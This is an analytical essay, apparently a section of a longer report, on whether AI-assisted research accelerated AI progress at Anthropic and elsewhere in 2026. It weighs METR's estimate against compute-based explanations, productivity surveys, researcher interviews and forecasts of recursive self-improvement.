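Finally, faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra guesses that the required increase is now about tenfold, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside. That is worth more than ten times as many employees. The difference matters for the critical path, since ten people can't make a series of dependent decisions ten times as fast.

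The fourfold and ninefold figures depend heavily on the elasticity. With the manufacturing value of 0.7 and equal weights on labor and compute, doubling the speed would take about five times the labor, and tripling it about 26 times. The figures also depend on experiment compute having grown only as it did before. If compute grew faster too, a much smaller increase in labor would be enough, because doubling both inputs doubles the speed.

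### Tadepalli's case for compute

Tadepalli argued on November 28 that Anthropic probably did increase its experiment compute. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, "compute" means compute used for research and development. In this formula, the value of one more chip depends on the ratio of labor to compute. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, an extra chip contributes about 2.1 times as much as before, and stays more valuable until the company has four times as many chips. A company that can buy chips at a constant price therefore has a reason to increase compute in step with AI's contribution to labor.

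The table shows the effect of a fourfold increase in labor with different amounts of experiment compute, relative to what the company would have had anyway. The shares use a logarithmic scale because the two effects multiply. The last column splits METR's 80% between AI and compute and leaves the remaining 20% to other causes.

| Experiment compute | Speed of software progress | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
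|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.1 times | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 81% | 65% |
| 2 times | 2.9 times | 71% | 57% |
| 4 times | 4 times | 55% | 44% |

Tadepalli's estimate, in the bottom row, is 44% for AI and 36% for compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, describes the assumptions behind the estimate and how wrong they would have to be for METR's figure to hold.

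The most doubtful assumption is that each extra unit of compute costs the same. Anthropic has to buy chips that other companies also want, or take them from training and customers, so the cost probably rises. Barlark reports that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of another unit rises about 2.5 times whenever compute doubles. In the example, this increase in cost would limit the increase in compute to about 1.5 times, as in the second row. AI would then produce about 80% of the joint effect but only about 65% of the whole acceleration. If labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

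Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. AI could get 80% of the credit only if the company had made less than a third of the optimal reallocation after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because leading companies constantly think about how to allocate compute. A much larger exponent for labor would also support METR's case, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, labor's exponent should be below 0.55, which would reduce AI's share further.

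These answers are reasonable, but the argument is still a deduction about what a sensible company would do, and it includes no measurement of how much experiment compute Anthropic added.

Public figures on compute spending give some indirect support. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, as estimated by You, was more than double its quarterly average for the first half of 2026. Growth at the company's usual fourfold annual rate would have raised spending by about 70%. But the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs, and both include the cost of serving customers. The jump also came months after the acceleration began.

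### Removed or paid for

METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because AI's contribution can be measured with or without the extra compute it leads a company to buy. The company in the bottom row of the table would have had no reason to buy the extra chips without AI, so by the first measure AI is responsible for the whole fourfold speedup. With AI but without the extra chips, its research would have gone only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli suggests a charitable reading in which METR counted the effect of extra compute as part of AI's effect, since the compute became useful only once AI arrived.

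The relevant measure of reorganization is how fast research goes with unchanged compute. If Anthropic's researchers doubled their pace with the experiment compute they would have had anyway, they found a way around some of the bottleneck. If they did it by using much more compute, the bottleneck was still there, and Anthropic spent money to ease it. Both approaches could produce equally good models, but a company with a fixed supply of chips could copy only the first, and a legal limit on research compute would slow the second much more. This is why Tadepalli thinks his result favors regulations that restrict research compute.

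According to Barlark, METR found that experiment compute was unlikely to be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is true because Anthropic can obtain more compute. One company can do this by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole can't increase its compute faster than the world's stock of AI chips grows, except by diverting chips from serving customers.

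Comments from Anthropic's researchers suggest that they use AI mostly to run more experiments. One told METR that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so researchers left some experiments undone, whereas now they try far more ideas. Barlark quotes another as saying that people can "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and a third as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Researchers used to have to judge whether an idea was worth the time it took to code, but now they can more often run the experiment to find out. This makes research faster but more dependent on compute, whereas a company with a fixed supply of compute would need its research to depend on it less.

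Still, a few remarks can't show how compute use changed across the company. Ten quick tests of small models might use less compute than one carelessly chosen large experiment, and Anthropic could have made its experiments more informative in ways it wants to keep secret.

### Estimates of researchers' productivity

A reliable measure of how much AI helps each researcher could help decide between these explanations. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress doubles if labor increases 3.5-fold while compute stays the same, or if both double. The available estimates of AI's effect on labor fall on both sides of these values.

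| Evidence | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by METR, spring 2026 | Users of AI tools | 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | 130 research employees | 4 times the output |
| Code merged, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic engineers | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | Anthropic employees | 12 times as fast |

The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji. Cotra notes it is close to her 10-fold estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. People may report how much faster they finish the tasks they give to AI and forget the rest of their work. They may also count work they would not have thought worth doing without AI.

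In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR had expected speed to overstate value, and it suspects that even the value figures may be too high. On the same question about value, participants put AI's effect at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026.

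Earlier company surveys had more basic faults. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition for such claims. AI provides a fourfold speedup if Anthropic would be equally happy having no AI but technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. In April, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were this useful. The definition is helpful because it includes activities that AI doesn't speed up, although nobody can run the experiment it describes.

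Anthropic reports that the amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, when Claude wrote more than 80% of it. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

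The growth in code may also be partly a result of better models rather than a cause of them. A model trained with more compute would score higher on benchmarks and write more code, even if the extra code did nothing to improve the next model.

### When code review can't keep up

In its June 2026 account, Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. By then, the company had added an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they go into the codebase.

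Anthropic found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, bugs that skilled engineers had missed. Because it would not have caught the rest, automated review could work well as an extra check without being a safe replacement for human review. If people still have to approve important changes, their time continues to limit how quickly those changes can be made.

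Code review is one bottleneck that AI labor can ease, because it is limited by human attention. An automated reviewer costs little compared with a large experiment, and a company can run as many copies as it needs. Anthropic says that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, though they still use compute. It also says that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a team can run and how quickly.

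An AI agent with better research judgment would avoid more dead ends, so it would need fewer experiments to reach the same result. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of each session, preferred the suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had done badly, but the improvement between the two models took only about five months.

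People still make most of the larger decisions. According to Brinsa, METR's account mainly describes AI helping researchers, though employees reported early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training. Anthropic has started to publish figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. In one week in July, 12% of research compute went to AI-driven research. It is hard to convert that figure into a share of the research, because agents could lead thousands of small experiments while people direct a few very large ones. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027.

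### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Agents already do a large amount of work at OpenAI. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that the company's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor. In June, agents' total effort was still below that of people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000. At $2 an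 hour each, $7,000 would rent about 145 H100s for a full day. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its prices, but this is still a lot of compute that it could otherwise use for experiments.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI says the rise coincided with both greater use of its coding agent, Codex, and more available compute, so it is hard to interpret for the same reason as Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, and says compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

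Data on the size of experiments would help show whether researchers run more of them because they have more compute or because their work has been reorganized. Suppose the number of experiments per person doubles. If experiment compute per person also doubles, the average experiment is as large as before, and the added compute accounts for the increase. If compute per person stays the same, the average experiment is half as large, which would suggest reorganization, provided the smaller experiments lead to equally good decisions. A second installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, presents research experiments alongside the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing the two could show whether more experiments go with faster progress, but separating the effects of labor and compute would also require figures on how much compute the experiments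 used.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is mostly about particular AI systems, such as AlphaEvolve, rather than the company's overall pace of research. AlphaEvolve clearly gets more from existing chips, but its gains of about 1% could explain only a tiny part of an acceleration like the one METR estimated at Anthropic.

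## Interviews and forecasts

AI has made researchers at the leading companies more productive, but no company has hundreds of times as much research labor as before. Interviewers have therefore asked researchers to imagine what might happen if one did.

### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to suppose that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much research labor. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips. This scenario is more favorable to faster progress than one with a fixed supply of chips, because the copies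 don't use compute that would otherwise go to experiments.

Most of the five interviewees thought the running time of experiments would be the main limit. They still expected AI to progress faster, and Forethought summarizes their estimates as a speedup of 2 to 20 times.

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Effect of having no bugs | Effect of using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
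| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | more than having no bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

In the CES model with equal weights, 900 times the labor makes research twice as fast if the elasticity is 0.5 and 20 times as fast if it is about 0.93. The answers therefore cover nearly the whole range already in dispute.

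Some researchers' individual estimates are also hard to reconcile with their overall forecasts. Researcher 3 gave separate estimates for the gains from removing bugs, designing experiments better, making them smaller and allocating resources better. These multiply to a speedup of at least 400 times, but Researcher 3 expected progress to be only 20 times as fast. Researcher 5's four estimates multiply to about 1.5 at most, yet Researcher 5 expected three years of progress in one year. Researcher 3's gains might overlap, and Researcher 5's might come partly from other sources, but these are clearly rough guesses.

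The researchers disagreed on whether the speedup would grow or shrink over longer periods. Researcher 4 thought three years of progress would come ten times as fast, but ten years of progress only about three times as fast. Researcher 5 expected a larger speedup for the ten years than for the three. One interviewee thought that once people had used up the readily available algorithmic gains, further gains would diminish without more compute. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labor would bring it much sooner.

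### More small experiments, or better ones

The interviewees generally expected abundant labor to help small experiments more than large ones. A small experiment mainly requires time to write the code. Teams usually remove most of the bugs at smaller sizes before running a large experiment, and one researcher said companies already used their chips very efficiently in large runs.

The researchers interviewed disagreed about how far many small experiments could replace large ones, as the last column of the table shows. One pointed out that some methods work only at scale. For example, reinforcement learning from human ratings might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Choosing the smallest size that still gives a useful answer would partly solve this. Later tests suggest that both sides were partly right, since small runs are very good for finding learning rates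 but less reliable for comparing datasets.

Interviewees also disagreed about how much better judgment in choosing experiments would help. One said good researchers already choose well, and that random variation in results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments provide most of the value, so a company that picked more of those could gain a lot.

These interviews predate reasoning models, and some of the answers are now outdated. One researcher said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, used little compute and was limited mainly by talent. That is less true now that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of compute.

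### Slower companies and better ones

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, AI Futures Project asks instead how much a company would lose if it had less labor. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute. The staff numbers come from a reader's summary in the comments on the LessWrong version.

| Company | Working time | Research staff | Quality of staff |
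|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | one week | 800 | no better than today's median |
| NormalCorp | one year | 4,000 | like today's |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | among the world's best |

AI Futures Project guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time SlowCorp took. If having so much less labor slows research that much, the argument goes, having much more should speed it up a lot. One commenter thinks a software intelligence explosion is likely if AutomatedCorp would be more than 15 times as fast as NormalCorp.

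But a large loss from less labor doesn't imply a large gain from more. SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's total labor, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, SlowCorp would make less than 1% of NormalCorp's progress, while AutomatedCorp would make only twice NormalCorp's progress. Someone could therefore rightly expect SlowCorp to make very little progress without expecting much from AutomatedCorp.

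A reply in the LessWrong discussion is that today's balance of labor and compute isn't special. Compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years or so after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and it remained useful. The usual objection is that the number of near-frontier experiments didn't grow. One commenter answers that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, trained with about 10^25 operations instead of 1,000 times as many, and so run many experiments near full size. The commenter estimates that this would set the company back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would make up in about five months if research then went ten times as fast.

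This does reorganize research, and it needs no new technique for predicting large runs from small ones. It works only if a model of that size can become capable enough and the methods researchers need to discover also work at that size. Another participant doubted that any number of experiments on models as small as GPT-2 could have led to tool use or reasoning models, because models that small might be too weak to learn either skill.

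In another thought experiment, a company keeps the same number of people and the same chips, but all its researchers are as good as its best. The eight AI researchers who were asked about this gave a median guess of a sixfold speedup. The question is useful because it concerns judgment rather than the amount of labor. But a company's best researchers may get so much done partly because they have more chips and first choice of projects, which the company couldn't give to everyone.

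### Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025

The eight researchers and engineers Owen interviewed in 2024 also predicted how much of their work AI would automate within five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four made predictions in between.

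The optimists were closest, though even they seem to have been too cautious about timing. By late 2026, just over two years after Owen's interviews, agents at leading companies were already writing code and running experiments. In METR's spring 2026 survey of AI users, the median gain in value was close to or above the pessimist's upper limit. The interviewees were right that AI would take over coding first. They also raised the possibility that agents would need a lot of compute, particularly if they ran their own experiments, and OpenAI's heaviest users now consume thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

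The low estimates in Forethought's interviews look doubtful too. Anthropic appears to have roughly doubled its pace with far less than 900 times the labor. Part of the speedup may come from extra compute, though, which the interviewers' scenario ruled out.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, collected forecasts from eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting contests. Both groups estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute includes both larger training runs and better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters.

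Neither group expected physical compute to grow much faster, so better software would have to provide nearly all of the acceleration. Software would have to improve five times as fast as before if it used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute, or four times as fast if it used to contribute two-thirds.

METR then asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the AI forecasters' median barely moved, to 20.5%. They may have expected such AI anyway, or thought something else would still slow progress. They put the chance of the acceleration above 50% only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

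The forecast is still open, but the last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. A doubling at one company, measured by benchmark scores, would not be enough. The medians are weak evidence of what experts in general believed, because there were only 18 participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Lambert's three frictions

Lambert, writing in Interconnects in March 2026, agrees that AI now helps to improve AI, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential because more agents and compute also bring more repetition and waste. His disagreement with others is partly about the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback in which AI helps to improve AI, while Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

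His first friction is that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers make many improvements work together. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. He remembers that during his PhD there was similar excitement about automated searches for model designs and settings, which never changed his job. The trial in which agents chose training data supports his view, since all three of Claude's models ended up worse at mathematics than when they started.

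Lambert also thinks the benefit of adding agents falls quickly. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Agents that set tasks for one another might avoid this limit on human supervisors, but Lambert expects AI models to hit the same problem soon. His stronger point is that similar models propose similar solutions, though organizing agents into separate teams has helped.

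The third friction is that people will keep control of the chips. Lambert says the improvements AI makes today use less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts that companies will let AI spend billions on research by itself. He considers this a small obstacle, but it could matter a lot for reorganization, because agents can't show that a cheap experiment replaces an expensive one unless people let them run both. Still, $1 million a day is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, so an agent with that budget could already run something close to a near-frontier experiment.

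### Naam's diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found a gap of less than a factor of two. The two calculations measure the feedback differently. Naam says better data could change his answer, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

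The most striking evidence in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) comes from OpenAI, where the average researcher's token use reportedly rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. If the relationship were steady, using ten times as many tokens would lead to roughly 25% more experiments. This is good evidence against treating AI use as a measure of research output.

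It is weaker evidence about whether labor can replace compute. If chips limit the number of experiments, extra thinking can't raise that number much, but it can help researchers choose better ones. A company that successfully reorganized its research might run fewer experiments and learn more.

Naam also argues that running many agents in parallel helps them solve problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder ones. He suspects that the structure of machine learning problems may be partly responsible, in which case better coordination wouldn't remove the limit. The available tests are small, and he wants more data.

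Another of Naam's arguments, as Smith (2026) summarizes it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, was that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. That argument has since weakened. METR published its assessment of Anthropic less than six weeks after Naam's first article. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more in research spending. One would expect this if companies were getting past the bottleneck partly by spending more.

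### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who once expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, now expects it by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He argues that AI research and mathematics both suit AI because they reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, and because they let AI practice on problems with checkable answers.

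Patel also responds to Lambert's worry about narrow measures. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he points out that researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it worked just as well for generating text and images. He suggests testing new methods on general abilities, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. A method that improved several of these abilities would probably be useful elsewhere.

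But a result that is easy to check can still take a lot of time and compute to obtain. A computer can check a mathematical proof without training anything, whereas checking a new pretraining method means training a model. Lin and colleagues estimate that one such test takes almost two days on a chip, even for a small model. Patel's comparison is a good reason to expect AI to become better at research, but it doesn't show that better researchers could do without the large experiments.

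### Judging methods nobody has used

Researchers inside companies know things that outsiders can't easily measure, such as which jobs are waiting for chips and which promising ideas failed at scale. A commenter on *Slow corporations* quotes an interview with Patel in which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas says that researchers already have long lists of ideas, and that the hard part is deciding which to pursue, because a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one. Such testimony can show where to look for a bottleneck, and collecting it doesn't require a special experiment.

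Interview evidence is much less reliable about how research would work after a reorganization than about how it works now. Forethought's interviewers first asked each researcher to choose a past project that had lasted at least a month and estimate how long it would take with abundant AI labor. Because the project stayed the same, the answers mostly measure how much faster people could take the same steps. The interviewers then asked about ways around the bottlenecks, but most of the suggestions were improvements to current practice, such as having fewer bugs.

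One commenter on *Slow corporations* argues that SlowCorp would do badly partly because it would have to use methods designed for companies with far more labor per chip. If AI research had always been so short of labor and time, researchers might have learned to spread pretraining over enough chips to finish in a day, and automated hyperparameter tuning much earlier. That better-adapted SlowCorp is the fair comparison for judging AutomatedCorp, but the commenter finds it hard to imagine ("who even knows what that world looks like").

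*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for tests instead, but interviews could help design them. An interviewer could ask researchers to redesign a finished project to use a tenth of the chips, and their company could then run the new version to see whether it led to the same decision as the original.
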